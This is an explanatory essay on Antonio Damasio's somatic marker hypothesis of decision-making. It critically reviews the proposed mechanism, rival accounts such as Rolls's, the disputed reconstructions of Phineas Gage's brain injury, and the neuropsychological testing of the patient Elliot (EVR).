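# Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis and the brain-damaged patients behind it

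## What the hypothesis says and how the mechanism is meant to work

The somatic marker hypothesis is the neurologist Antonio Damasio's theory of how people make decisions. It tries to explain why some people with damage to the front of the brain make decisions that lose them money and hurt their families and friendships, even though they score normally on intelligence tests, remember facts and reason well through logical problems. Damasio proposes that certain bodily signals, learned from past outcomes, normally mark an option as good or bad and so leave fewer options to think about, and that these patients can no longer call up those signals.

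Damasio published the first version of the hypothesis in 1991 with Daniel Tranel and Hanna Damasio, his colleagues at the University of Iowa, and presented it to general readers in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Damasio (1996) gave a shorter, more technical statement for scientists in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*. In 1971 the neuroanatomist Walle Nauta had already suggested part of the idea, that a person choosing between courses of action compares the emotional responses each one evokes, and that frontal damage impairs this comparison. In *The somatic marker hypothesis*, a critical review of the theory, Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) find Nauta's conclusions remarkably similar to Damasio's, but credit Damasio with a much clearer account of the brain circuits and with ways of testing it.

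Damasio settled on emotion partly by ruling out other explanations. Tests of patients such as Elliot, whose case features heavily in the book, found no defect in knowledge, language, basic attention or working memory (the short-term store for material a person is using). But he noticed that the patients showed little emotion, and had little feeling, in situations that would normally provoke both. He concluded that the emotional defect helps to cause the bad decisions. This is a reasonable guess, but one injury can cause two unrelated defects, and the theory depends on showing that these two are related.

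### Brain regions and basic terms

The damage lies in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower and inner part of the front of the brain, above the eye sockets and near the midline. Areas of damaged or removed brain tissue, called lesions, seldom stop at anatomical borders. Damasio also defines the region broadly. As Dunn and colleagues point out, it includes much of the orbitofrontal cortex, the surface directly over the eyes, and other researchers describe similar patients as having orbitofrontal damage. Two laboratories can therefore disagree about the region while studying somewhat different lesions.

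The region's connections suit the role Damasio gives it. It receives signals, directly or indirectly, from all the senses and sends signals to the centres that control the internal organs. These centres include the amygdala, a cluster of nerve cells deep in the temporal lobe that sets off bodily reactions, and the hypothalamus, which regulates hormones. The somatosensory cortices, in which Damasio includes the insula, register the state of the body.

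Damasio distinguishes between emotion and feeling, words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. An emotion is a set of changes that a perception or thought triggers in the body and brain, such as a racing heart, a contracting gut and movements of the facial muscles. A feeling is the conscious perception of those changes, alongside the thought that started them. He takes this from William James, the nineteenth-century psychologist, who held that an emotion without its bodily symptoms would be only a cold intellectual perception. A somatic state is the condition of the body, meaning its organs, muscles and internal chemistry, or the brain's representation of that condition.

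Damasio also distinguishes primary from secondary emotions. Fright at a sudden scream is a primary emotion, which is inborn and which the amygdala can produce without the prefrontal cortex. Grief at a colleague's death is secondary because it depends on what the person has learned about death and about the colleague, and it requires the prefrontal cortex to activate the amygdala. Damasio places the patients' defect in secondary emotion. He therefore predicts a dissociation, in which one ability is damaged while others stay intact. Patients should still react to a loud noise but not to a picture whose emotional meaning comes from experience.

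To test such predictions, his team measured bodily change using the skin conductance response, a brief rise in the skin's electrical conductance caused by sweating, usually too slight for the person to notice. The experimenter passes a weak current between two electrodes on the skin and records a wave, whose height gives the size of the response. Scenes of horror and sexually explicit pictures both produce strong responses in healthy people, so the measure registers arousal but cannot show by itself whether the body is marking something as good or bad.

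### The high-reason view

Damasio contrasts his proposal with what he calls the high-reason view, the common-sense idea that people decide best when they keep emotion out and rely on logic. His example is the owner of a large business who has to decide whether to meet a possible client. The client could bring valuable trade but is the archenemy of the owner's best friend. Images quickly come to the owner's mind of the meeting, of the friend seeing them together, and of keeping the friendship but losing the business.

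On the high-reason view, the owner now runs a cost-benefit analysis of each scenario. The client promises some income at once and more later, so the owner must estimate how much and how fast. The owner must also weigh the possible loss of a friend and, because that loss will matter differently over time, assign it a rate of depreciation. To compare money and friendship meaningfully, the owner then has to convert them into a common currency. Most decisions involve far more than the two options considered here.

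In *Descartes' Error*, Damasio objects on practical grounds that attention and working memory have limited capacity, so the intermediate results would fade before the owner could use them. Someone who decided this way would take far too long, lose track and choose wrongly, or give up. Writing things down would ease the load on memory, but the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had shown that people's reasoning strategies have many flaws. Yet people often decide well in seconds or minutes, so Damasio infers that something besides calculation must be helping them.

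Damasio thinks he has watched a patient reason without the help of somatic markers. He once offered a man with ventromedial damage two dates for his next visit, a few days apart. For most of half an hour, the man went through reasons for and against each date, including other engagements and the likely weather. When the researchers told him to come on the second date, he said that was fine and left. Damasio thinks a healthy person would have sensed that the deliberation was embarrassing and a waste of time, and would have picked a date more or less at random. But he reports no measurement of the man's bodily signals during the deliberation, and a patient who simply had difficulty breaking off a task would have behaved in much the same way.

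### From a bad outcome to a marked option

The mechanism starts with learning. A person chooses an option, and a bad outcome follows, along with a painful bodily state. Suppose the business owner once lost a friend over a deal and spent weeks with a knot in the stomach. Such pairings accumulate throughout life, though Damasio thinks the formative ones date from childhood and adolescence, when parents and peers hand out much of the reward and punishment. The pairings build on inborn preferences for avoiding pain and seeking pleasure.

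According to Damasio's 1996 paper, the brain spreads its record of such an episode over several places. Networks across many regions of the cortex store the facts, such as who did what and what came of it. The bodily state needs no permanent record, because the body can produce it again. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex holds only the link between that type of situation and that type of bodily state. Damasio calls the link "dispositional", meaning that it contains just the potential to set off the emotion again, not the facts or the emotion itself. In his account, the patients have an odd profile because a lesion in this region removes the link. They can still describe a situation and foresee its likely outcomes, but doing so no longer brings on the bodily state that used to come with them.

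When a similar choice comes up later, the owner pictures the friend's reaction. The relevant facts return as images, and at nearly the same moment signals from those images activate the stored link. The ventromedial cortex then acts on the amygdala and related centres, and the old state returns by one of two routes. In the body loop, the body changes, and nerves and hormones signal the change to the brain. In the as-if loop, the body does not change, but the somatosensory cortices adopt roughly the pattern of activity that a real change would have caused.

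Damasio thinks that the as-if loop develops with age. A child has to go through the bodily state itself many times before the brain can produce the pattern as a shortcut that saves time and energy. He doubts that the shortcut feels quite the same as the real bodily state. The brain cannot predict exactly how the body will respond to a burst of nerve signals and hormones, so a purely internal version could only replay patterns from a fixed stock. In the book he uses this point to argue that not all our feelings can be as-if feelings.

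By either route, a somatic state accompanies the image of an outcome and marks it, which is why Damasio calls it a somatic marker. An unpleasant state acts as an alarm and a pleasant one as an incentive. An overt marker is one the person consciously feels, and most people would call it a gut feeling. A covert marker biases the choice without being consciously felt. A marker can go unfelt because the person's attention is elsewhere, or because the emotional response releases chemicals such as dopamine that alter how the brain processes information. Damasio suggests that covert markers are the source of intuition. He does not specify how the brain reduces signals from organs, muscles, glands and blood vessels to a single judgment of good or bad. Dunn and colleagues count this among the theory's more serious gaps.

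The owner may then drop the idea of the meeting at once or examine it more carefully, and cost-benefit analysis can go ahead on the remaining options. A pleasant marker can also help people endure something unpleasant. When the owner and staff of a failing firm accept lower pay and longer hours, the thought of the firm's recovery produces a positive state that outweighs the immediate prospect. Damasio explains willpower in these terms. Without markers, he says, options become virtually equal, and patients decide either slowly and with many errors or randomly and on impulse. Because the theory allows for both slow and impulsive decisions, it is hard to refute with case histories alone.

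In the full hypothesis, a somatic state not only labels an outcome but also boosts attention and working memory, so that the image of an important outcome stays in mind long enough for reasoning to use it. Damasio argues that a mind full of competing images needs some order of priority, that ranking them requires criteria, and that somatic markers supply those criteria. He supposes that markers boost attention and working memory by acting on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper and outer side of the frontal lobe. This added role makes the theory harder to test. Dunn and colleagues observe that if markers work through attention and working memory, the theory's predictions become difficult to tell apart from those of theories with no bodily signal.

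### The limits Damasio sets

In this account, markers assist deliberation but do not replace it. Damasio writes that they may not be sufficient for normal decisions, and he does not try to explain the reasoning that follows after a marker has acted. He also does not offer a theory of the whole frontal lobe, which he expects to perform several separate functions. Patients with lesions in other parts of the lobe may decide badly for other reasons.

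Damasio proposes the mechanism mainly for personal and social choices, because that is where he has evidence. He finds it plausible that evolution extended the same system to other decisions, so that the system that helps people choose friends also helps an architect design a house with a dry basement, but this is conjecture.

Markers can also mislead. Most people feel safer driving than flying, although driving is far more dangerous, and Damasio attributes this to the emotional force of an imagined plane crash. The day before the appointment-book episode, that patient had driven to the laboratory over icy roads. He saw a woman ahead of him skid on a patch of ice, brake in panic and end up in a ditch, and he then drove calmly across the same patch. Damasio grants that lacking a normal marker mechanism was an enormous advantage here. Markers also depend on what a culture rewards and punishes,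 and he does not expect people to form useful ones in a defective culture.

### Does the signal have to come from the body?

The example of the business owner makes it hard to believe that people calculate everything, so something has to cut down the options. But the example does not show that a bodily state, or a copy of one in the brain, does this.

One of Damasio's own examples shows the gap. The biologist Leslie Real found that worker bumblebees learn which colour of flower is likely to hold nectar, apparently after as few as three visits, and then land on that colour more often. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski proposed a model of how this could work. When the bee finds nectar, a system of nerve cells that probably uses the chemical octopamine sends signals to the bee's visual and motor systems, and the next time the bee sees that colour, it is more inclined to land. Damasio uses the example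 in *Descartes' Error* to show that a simple automatic device can produce what looks like clever choice, without consciousness or reasoning. He adds that he does not believe there is a bee brain hidden inside ours. But in the device he describes, a reward signal inside the nervous system is enough to bias the choice, without any change in the bee's organs or any map of its body.

Dunn and colleagues make a similar point about reinforcement learning, a family of algorithms that estimate the value of each action from past rewards and favour the actions with higher estimates. These algorithms can handle uncertainty, and researchers have worked out in some detail how brain anatomy could implement them. In 2005 the Iowa laboratory itself used one to model choices in its own card game, without referring to somatic markers. Mental rules of thumb like those Kahneman and Tversky studied would also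 narrow the options. A defender could reply that the algorithm describes what the marker system computes, but that would preserve the idea of a marker while giving the body no separate role.

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls has pressed this objection since the 1990s and offers a rival account. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls (2025) holds that the orbitofrontal cortex and the amygdala work out whether a stimulus is rewarding or punishing, and that their outputs guide behaviour directly through the cingulate cortex and the striatum, regions involved in learning and selecting actions. He argues that the brain must already have assigned a value before it can trigger a fitting bodily reaction, so sending the result out to the heart and gut and reading it back would be inefficient and noisy. The readings would also be crude, because measurements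 of heart rate, breathing, skin conductance and hormones can roughly separate anger from fear but do not make much finer distinctions. Rolls does agree with Damasio that emotion can settle a decision when a person cannot gather all the evidence that reasoning needs.

Damasio argues that decision-making involves bodily signals partly because of how it evolved. Long before people made decisions such as choosing a career, brains used pain, pleasure and the regulation of the body to select responses that were good for survival over bad ones. Natural selection tends to reuse what works, so newer kinds of decision would have kept this connection to the body. Damasio also argues from how the brain represents reward and punishment. Social situations bring both, and with them pain, pleasure and emotion. Since the brain represents all of these through the somatosensory system, he considers the involvement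 of bodily signals inevitable.

The evolutionary answer weakens the complaint about inefficiency, because evolution leaves many roundabout designs in place. But it explains why such a bodily system might exist without showing that it does. The argument about representation assumes that the brain registers value as a state of the body, which Rolls denies.

In the discussion printed with Damasio's 1996 paper, the Cambridge psychologist Barry Everitt asked whether altering the bodily changes would alter people's choices. Damasio replied that in most circumstances adults use the as-if loop, which bypasses the body entirely, so changes in the body should have relatively little effect, though he thought the question needed more study. This shifted the emphasis from two years earlier, when he had presented the as-if loop as a supplement to the body loop and called the balance between them an open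 empirical question. The new emphasis protects the hypothesis against the objection that the body loop is too slow, and against experiments that only block feedback from the body, such as those researchers later ran with the card game.

It also brings Damasio closer to Rolls, since both now think that emotion usually guides everyday decisions through processes inside the brain. They still disagree about whether the somatosensory cortices have to take part. Rolls thinks it most unlikely that an emotional decision about something seen would require activity there, but he acknowledges that patients with more damage to the somatosensory cortex have greater impairment in the emotions they report. Their damage often lies in and around the insula, just behind the orbitofrontal cortex, and Rolls suspects that it may have interrupted the orbitofrontal cortex's connections. The covert route through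 dopamine makes the two positions harder to separate. Damasio counts it as part of the emotional response, but a chemical signal that biases choice without any map of the body is hard to distinguish from the bee's reward system.

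## Phineas Gage: reconstructing a brain injury from a skull

Damasio opens *Descartes' Error* with Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who had died more than 130 years earlier. Gage survived an iron bar passing through the front of his brain, and his doctor reported that the injury had changed his character. Damasio treats the case as the first hint that damage to one part of the brain can ruin a person's judgement and social conduct while leaving language and intelligence intact. How far the case supports the somatic marker hypothesis depends on where the bar went and how Gage behaved afterwards, and researchers still disagree about both.

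### The accident and Harlow's reports

On 13 September 1848 Gage, aged 25, was leading a crew blasting rock near Cavendish, Vermont. He was packing gunpowder into a drilled hole with a tamping iron, a pointed bar that was 3 feet 7 inches long and an inch and a quarter thick and weighed just over 13 pounds. He turned his head towards his men, the iron struck rock, and the powder exploded. The iron entered below his left cheekbone, passed behind his left eye and came out through the top of his head. Gage spoke within minutes and rode to his hotel sitting up in an ox cart.

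John Harlow, a local physician, took over Gage's treatment and wrote a first account that November. In *Passage of an Iron Rod through the Head*, Harlow describes putting one index finger into the hole in the skull and the other into the wound in the cheek without meeting resistance. Gage then developed an infection and lay half-conscious for about ten days. Four weeks after the accident, Harlow found his memory as good as ever but noted that he could not judge size or money accurately. For example, Gage would not have accepted $1,000 for a few pebbles he had picked up at work. Harlow promised to describe the mental effects in a later paper, which appeared twenty years later.

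In his 1868 paper, Harlow described Gage before the accident as a shrewd, energetic man who carried out his plans. Afterward Gage was "fitful, irreverent, indulging at times in the grossest profanity", impatient of advice, and quick to drop each new plan for another. His employers refused to give him his job back, and friends said he was "no longer Gage". Harlow concluded that the injury had upset the balance between Gage's intellect and his "animal propensities".

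In *Unpleasantness in Vermont*, the first chapter of *Descartes' Error*, Damasio interprets this as a dissociation, with character impaired and attention, memory, language and intelligence apparently intact. Harlow's account only partly fits that interpretation, because he also wrote that Gage's intellectual faculties were "decidedly impaired, but not totally lost". Damasio quotes this remark without treating it as a difficulty. Gage never had a detailed psychological assessment, as *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* (Thiebaut de Schotten et al., 2015) points out, so the claim that his intelligence was normal is based on a doctor's general impressions.

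### A skull but no brain

Harlow could not show which part of the brain the iron had destroyed. His contemporaries Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke had traced language disorders to particular areas by examining patients' brains after death. Gage died in San Francisco after a series of seizures, and no one performed an autopsy. Harlow had lost touch with Gage and learned of his death only about six years later. He persuaded Gage's sister to have the grave opened, and the family sent him the skull and the tamping iron, which are now at Harvard.

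Damasio dates Gage's death to 21 May 1861, but Gage died on 21 May 1860. The mistake seems to go back to Harlow, since *A Wonderful Skull*, an August 1868 report of his paper, already gives May 1861.

Without a brain to examine, doctors could fit the injury to their theories. Eugène Dupuy, who opposed the idea that separate brain areas have separate functions, argued in the 1870s that the iron had destroyed Gage's language area. Because Gage could still speak, Dupuy concluded that language could not depend on that area. The physiologist David Ferrier replied that the iron had missed the language and motor areas and hit the prefrontal cortex, and he linked this damage to Gage's change in character.

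### The 1994 reconstruction

More than a century later, Hanna Damasio used a computer to try to reconstruct Gage's injury. *The Return of Phineas Gage* (1994), by Damasio, Grabowski and colleagues, reported the work in *Science*, which printed an erratum later that year. Albert Galaburda, a Harvard neurologist, photographed the skull from several angles and measured the distances between the damaged bone and standard landmarks. Hanna Damasio and Thomas Grabowski used the photographs and measurements to build a three-dimensional model of the skull and work out what brain would best fit inside it. Randall Frank, an engineer, then simulated the passage of an iron of the right dimensions through that brain along the possible paths.

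The team used the surviving bone to rule out many paths for the iron. Gage's lower jaw was unbroken, the iron had only grazed the arch of his cheekbone, and the socket of his last upper molar was whole, although the tooth was gone. The team therefore kept the path a set distance from each of these. They also excluded paths through the front of the lateral ventricle, a fluid-filled cavity inside the brain. According to Study Mind's *Damasio (Brain)*, a set of revision notes on the paper, the team tried 20 entry points and 16 exit points and modelled the damage for the five most likely paths.

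The reconstruction placed the damage on the underside and inner surfaces of the prefrontal cortex in both hemispheres, with more severe damage on the left. The damage therefore included part of the ventromedial region, on which the somatic marker hypothesis depends. In the reconstruction, the injury spared the motor areas, Broca's language area and the outer surface of the frontal lobes. The sparing of the outer surface mattered to Damasio because damage there disrupts attention and calculation, which could also explain poor decisions.

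### Did the iron reach the right side?

Two later teams concluded that the iron never crossed the midline. The 1994 team had relied on photographs and measurements of the skull, but Ratiu, Talos and colleagues (2004) used a CT scan in *The Tale of Phineas Gage, Digitally Remastered*. They found that the gap in the bone where the iron entered is only about half as wide as the iron at its thickest. They inferred that the skull cracked and hinged open as the iron went through, and that soft tissue then pulled the pieces back into place. In their model, the injury is confined to the left frontal lobe.

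Ratiu's team also argued that the iron had missed the large vein that runs along the midline under the top of the skull. Harlow had written in 1848 that it tore this vein, which would put the iron within millimetres of the right hemisphere. The team rejected this observation, though they relied on Harlow's clinical notes for much else.

Van Horn, Irimia and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping Connectivity Damage in the Case of Phineas Gage*, used the same CT scan as Ratiu's team, so the agreement between the two later studies is not fully independent. To allow for differences between brains, they fitted scans of 110 right-handed men aged 25 to 36 to Gage's skull, where Ratiu's team had used one normal brain. They then averaged the damage along their best estimate of the iron's path. On average, the iron hit about 4% of the cortex, almost none of it on the right.

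Van Horn and colleagues trace the disagreement over the right side largely to Gage's jaw. If his mouth was closed, the iron had to tilt further to the right to miss the jawbone. If it was open, a path that stays on the left fits all the marks on the skull. They prefer the open mouth because, they say, Harlow noted that Gage was speaking to his men, but in his 1848 report Harlow says only that Gage had turned his head to look after them. The unbroken jaw is better evidence, and Ratiu had already used it, along with the angle of entry, to argue that Gage's mouth was open.

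The teams also differ on what the iron did within the left frontal lobe. Van Horn's team estimated that it destroyed about 91% of one of the main grooves on the underside, above the eye socket. This groove falls within Damasio's broad definition of the ventromedial region. But they estimated that the iron destroyed only about 0.5% of the straight gyrus, the strip of the underside next to the midline. They also estimated that it destroyed a fifth of the middle frontal gyrus, which lies on the outer surface that the 1994 team thought intact, and much of the front edge of the left insula, one of the body-sensing regions in Damasio's theory. If these figures are right, Gage is a poor example of damage limited to the ventromedial region.

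Van Horn's main addition was to estimate the damage to white matter, the nerve fibres that connect brain regions. The iron cut through about 11% of it, although the figure varied a good deal between brains. The severed fibres included part of the uncinate fasciculus, a bundle that links the orbitofrontal cortex with the amygdala. Damage to this link is compatible with Damasio's account of secondary emotion. But the iron also cut connections to many other regions, and any of these losses could have contributed to the change in Gage's behaviour.

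The case for a left-sided path is now stronger, although *Phineas Gage, Neuroscience's Most Famous Patient* (Kean, 2014) reports that the Damasios still stood by their paper. Flying bone and the infection that followed must also have destroyed tissue outside the iron's path, and nobody can say how much or on which side. Brains also differ in shape and position inside the skull, and a difference of a few millimetres determines whether a region was hit. Van Horn and colleagues accept that researchers can never be confident which tissue Gage lost.

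### What Gage did afterwards

Damasio tells the rest of Gage's life as a steady decline. Gage takes jobs on horse farms and, "one gathers", quits on a whim or loses them through poor discipline. He becomes a circus attraction, goes to South America, and ends in California unable to hold a steady job. Damasio imagines that a visitor to San Francisco would probably have found him drinking and brawling. He presents this as a guess, but writers tend to repeat guesses about Gage as facts. Kean quotes the line about brawling as if Damasio had asserted it, in an article criticising such embellishment.

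The psychologist and historian Malcolm Macmillan began looking for original records of the case in the 1970s and found very few. By his count, "no more than a couple hundred words" describe how Gage changed. Harlow gives no timeline for the symptoms and does not say whether they improved. He reports that Gage swore "at times" but mentions no crime or violence. He also says Gage told his nieces and nephews invented stories of his adventures, which could have been a symptom of brain damage or just an uncle entertaining children.

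Harlow's account of Gage's working life is also less bleak than Damasio's. According to Harlow's 1868 report, Gage looked after horses at a livery stable for a year and a half. He appeared at Barnum's Museum in New York, which was not a circus, and left in 1852 for Valparaíso, Chile, with a man who was setting up a coach line. He stayed in Chile for years, until his health failed. He then worked for a farmer in California, and began moving from place to place after his seizures started. Epilepsy could explain that restlessness at least as well as a lasting change of character could.

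Macmillan thinks the years in Chile show that Gage partly recovered. A coach driver controlled each horse's rein with a different finger, had to steer through traffic on rough mountain roads, and probably looked after the horses and collected the fares. Macmillan doubts that an impulsive man could have done this, and suggests that the fixed routine helped Gage regain control. Macmillan's collaborator Matthew Lena found a statement by a doctor who had known Gage in Chile. The doctor described him as in good health, "with no impairment whatever of his mental faculties".

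This evidence counts against an unbroken decline, but it does not show that Gage's judgement was normal. The 1868 report says he drove a six-horse coach "occasionally", which is weaker than the seven years of steady driving that Kean describes. The doctor had not known Gage before the accident. A job with a set route and timetable also involves few of the open-ended choices that Damasio's patients fail at. Gage could have driven well for years while managing his own affairs badly.

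Henry Bigelow, a Harvard surgeon, was the only other physician to examine Gage at length. He had Gage under his care in Boston for several weeks about a year after the accident, and pronounced him "quite recovered in his faculties of body and mind". Bigelow probably tested little beyond movement and the senses, so he could easily have missed a change in character. Both doctors may also have seen what they expected to see. Schleim (2022), in *Neuroscience Education Begins With Good Science*, notes that Bigelow rejected the idea of specialised brain areas, while Harlow leaned towards phrenology, a popular doctrine that assigned each character trait to its own "organ" in the brain.

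Schleim also examined how scientists have retold Gage's story. He searched the Web of Science database for articles about Gage published from 1994 to 2020, found 59 records and judged 32 of them suitable. Seven of those were historical overviews that he could not score, which left 25.

| What the article reports | Articles (of 25) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gage's personality changed | 23 | 92% |
| He behaved somewhat like a psychopath, for example by lying or being violent | 13 | 52% |
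| He found new work and had a fairly stable life | 4 | 16% |
| Something other than the brain damage may explain the change | 1 | 4% |

The sample is small, and Schleim admits that he used the idea of psychopathy loosely. He thinks Gage probably behaved differently after the accident, but he objects that many authors quote Harlow without mentioning Bigelow or saying how thin the evidence is. Few consider that the trauma itself, or other people's reactions to his injured face, might have affected Gage's conduct.

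Harlow does not say what Gage felt, which is the most important gap in the record for the somatic marker hypothesis. He describes a man who was irritable and impatient, had "the animal passions of a strong man" and became very fond of pets, none of which suggests a lack of feeling. A defender of the hypothesis could still take the swearing and the disregard for other people as signs that Gage no longer felt embarrassment or concern. Hanna Damasio and colleagues wrote that this pattern of damage impairs the processing of emotion, "as confirmed by Gage's modern counterparts", meaning living patients with similar injuries.

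Antonio Damasio grants that no evidence shows whether Gage's values had changed or had merely stopped influencing his decisions, but he favours a version of the second explanation because of what he has seen in people with similar damage. To find out how a mind with such damage works, he studied patients he could test, above all Elliot, whom he calls a modern Phineas Gage.

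## Elliot and other patients: normal test results, failed decisions

Elliot was in his thirties when other doctors asked Damasio whether he had a real disease. He could not keep a job and was living in the custody of a sibling. He could not get disability benefits because several professionals had declared his mind intact, which implied that he was lazy or pretending. Gage had left behind a skull and a few pages of notes, but Damasio could scan Elliot's brain, test his reasoning and ask him what he felt.

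### The tumour and what followed

Before his illness, Elliot was a good husband and father who did well at a business firm. Then he developed severe headaches and trouble concentrating, and others had to finish or correct his work. He had a meningioma, a usually benign tumour of the membranes covering the brain. It had started near the midline, just above the nasal cavities, and grown to the size of a small orange, pressing both frontal lobes upward. Surgeons removed it along with the frontal tissue it had damaged.

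Elliot could still move, speak and think clearly, but he now needed prompting to get ready for work in the morning. In Damasio's example, Elliot understood a client's documents and knew how to sort them, but he might stop to read one for the rest of the day, or spend a whole afternoon considering whether to sort by date, size or relevance. He ignored repeated advice and lost the job, and then lost others. Against his friends' warnings he went into business with a disreputable partner, and the bankruptcy that followed took all his savings. His marriage and a brief second one both ended in divorce. Damasio explained that a neurological condition had caused these failures, and Elliot got his benefits.

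Elliot is a pseudonym for the patient whom Paul Eslinger and Damasio described in 1985 as EVR. Both accounts describe the same kind of tumour in the same place and the same history of bankruptcy and divorce, and Damasio mentions that Eslinger, then his student, helped test Elliot. *Opening the “Black Box”*, a review of frontal lobe research for sociologists, cites both the 1985 report and Damasio's later work for EVR, and gives his age at the time of the tumour as 35.

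Accounts based on the 1985 report add details. According to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, EVR had been a successful accountant, his two divorces came within two years, and he could take two hours or more to choose a restaurant. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026) adds that he had two well-adjusted children and was a leader in his community.

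Damasio describes the man with the appointment book, who was also the calm driver on the icy road, only as one of his patients with ventromedial damage. He uses Elliot's name freely elsewhere in the book, so he probably meant someone else. The appointment book story is easy to attribute to Elliot because it resembles the restaurant story.

### The lesion

Scans showed damage in both of Elliot's frontal lobes, with far more on the right. On the left, the damage was only in the orbital and medial areas, and the outer surface was intact. On the right, Elliot had lost the same areas and also the white matter in the core of the lobe, which left a large part of the right frontal cortex unable to function. The motor areas and Broca's area were intact. The basal forebrain, which lies just behind the frontal lobes and is necessary for memory, was also intact. The scans showed no damage elsewhere in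 the brain.

Damasio emphasises the ventromedial damage, which he believes Elliot shared with Gage. But Elliot's right frontal lobe had lost much more than its ventromedial part, so his case cannot show that ventromedial damage alone is enough to ruin decisions. Damasio's best reply is that Elliot did well on tests of attention and working memory, which usually decline when the outer part of the frontal lobe stops working.

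### What the standard tests showed

Another institution had already tested Elliot, found no sign of brain disease and recommended psychotherapy, which did not help. Damasio expected him to fail only the few tests that are sensitive to frontal damage, but Elliot passed those too.

His IQ was in the superior range, and he scored average or better on every part of the intelligence test. He also did well on memory tests with distractions. He correctly remembered every group of three consonants for up to 18 seconds while counting backwards, and he scored 95% on a test that required him to remember items through 15 seconds of arithmetic. Most patients with frontal damage do badly on such tests.

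The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test is the most widely used test of frontal lobe function. The person sorts cards by colour, shape or number, and must work out the rule from the examiner's responses. The examiner then changes the rule without warning. Patients with frontal damage often stick to the old rule, but Elliot completed six categories in seventy sorts, which Damasio says most of them cannot do. Elliot also made normal estimates from incomplete knowledge, on questions similar to how many giraffes live in New York City. His profile on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire, was also normal. Damasio reported in 1996 that patients of this type can also judge normally how recently and how often something has happened.

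Elliot's results are unusual even for someone with a tumour in this position. *Neuropsychological Outcomes after Surgery for Olfactory Groove Meningiomas* (2021) reports on 17 patients whose tumours grew in the same area above the nose. Their attention and mental flexibility were impaired before surgery and remained so a year afterwards, although most other abilities had improved. Damasio calls Elliot an especially pure version of the condition. His case is therefore valuable for ruling out other explanations, but many patients with similar damage may decide badly partly because they cannot concentrate or change their approach.

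### Social knowledge without a choice

Eslinger and Damasio tested whether Elliot had forgotten how people are supposed to behave. They asked him whether he would steal if he needed cash and was almost certain not to be caught, and whether he would buy or sell a stock after hearing about its recent performance. He answered much as the researchers would have. Jeffrey Saver, another of Damasio's colleagues, then tested him more formally with five tasks.

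| Task | What Elliot had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding options | Suggest ways out of four awkward situations, such as having broken a spouse's flowerpot | As many relevant solutions as the comparison group |
| Considering consequences | Continue four stories about temptation, such as a bank teller handing over too much money | Better than the comparison group |
| Reaching a goal | Explain how people in ten stories achieved a social goal, such as making friends in a new neighbourhood | No impairment |
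| Predicting outcomes | Choose the most likely sequel to each of 30 cartoons | Normal |
| Moral reasoning | Resolve and justify moral dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife | Between stages 4 and 5 on a five-stage scale |

The last result is particularly good, because studies suggest that only about 11% of middle-class American men reach stage 5 by age 36. After one session in which he listed many workable options, Elliot smiled and said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

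Damasio concluded that Elliot's decision-making failed late, at or near the point of choosing. Elliot could use his knowledge to think of options and foresee their consequences, but only the moral dilemmas had required him to commit to an answer. Damasio also points out that in real life each choice provokes a response from other people, which creates new options and new choices, while the tasks stopped after one round.

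The remark fits this conclusion, but it is weak evidence by itself. The situations were imaginary, Elliot had nothing to gain or lose, and a healthy person might also have had no strong preference. The 1991 paper by Saver and Damasio also leaves some doubt about where the process breaks down. *Changes in Cognition and Decision Making Capacity Following Brain Tumour Resection* summarizes it as reporting that the patient had difficulty choosing an option or carrying it out, which are different problems.

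Decisions may also fail before the final step of choosing, if a patient misreads other people. Damasio acknowledges that Saver's tasks relied almost entirely on language, whereas people in real life have to interpret faces, voices and gestures. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) tested how well 20 patients with ventromedial lesions, nine with dorsolateral lesions and 23 healthy volunteers interpreted nonverbal expressions of emotion. Only the ventromedial group did worse than the volunteers. Someone who misses the signs that a business partner is lying or a spouse is unhappy will make bad decisions even if the final step works normally. Elliot may not have had this difficulty, but his results on Saver's tasks do not rule it out.

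### To know but not to feel

Damasio admits that he concentrated on Elliot's intelligence at first and paid little attention to his emotions. When he returned to the case after a break, he noticed that Elliot described the collapse of his life like an uninvolved spectator. In many hours of conversation, Damasio never saw him sad, impatient or frustrated, and felt that Elliot's stories upset him more than they upset Elliot. Elliot's relatives also found him much calmer than before his illness. He rarely got angry, and when he did, it passed quickly.

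Damasio summarises Elliot's condition as "to know but not to feel". After one of the sessions in which Daniel Tranel showed him pictures of burning houses, collapsing buildings and people with terrible injuries, Elliot said that subjects that had once aroused strong emotion in him no longer caused any reaction, good or bad.

Tranel's picture experiments also tested whether the change was physical. Damasio, Tranel and Damasio (1990) reported in *Individuals with sociopathic behavior caused by frontal damage fail to respond autonomically* that patients with ventromedial damage responded normally to simple stimuli such as a loud noise but abnormally to socially meaningful ones. In the book, Damasio says the researchers compared patients with frontal damage, patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and healthy people, matched for age and education. They first startled the participants with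 a hand clap or a flash of light, or asked them to take a deep breath. The frontal patients produced normal skin conductance responses, so their nerves and sweat glands were working.

The participants then watched hundreds of slides without speaking. Most slides showed dull scenery or abstract patterns, but disturbing pictures appeared at random. Both comparison groups responded strongly to the disturbing pictures and not to the dull ones. Damasio writes that the frontal patients produced no responses at all. The team got the same result when it repeated the experiment with other pictures and other participants, and when it retested the same participants later.

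The frontal patients had been paying attention. Afterwards they could describe the pictures, say that a scene was frightening or sad, and recall roughly when it had appeared. One patient volunteered that he knew the pictures should have disturbed him but they had not.

Damasio's distinction between primary and secondary emotions predicts this pattern. The patient's comment matters because the electrodes can detect only changes in the body. If the as-if loop had still been working, a patient could have felt horrified despite a flat recording. But the participants only watched and had nothing to decide, so the experiment does not show whether a missing bodily response leads to a bad choice.

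### Does one defect cause the other?

Damasio suspected that Elliot's lack of emotion left him unable to value one option above another, which made his "decision-making landscape hopelessly flat". By 1994 Damasio had studied twelve patients with similar prefrontal damage, and he reports that all of them had flat emotions and poor decision-making.

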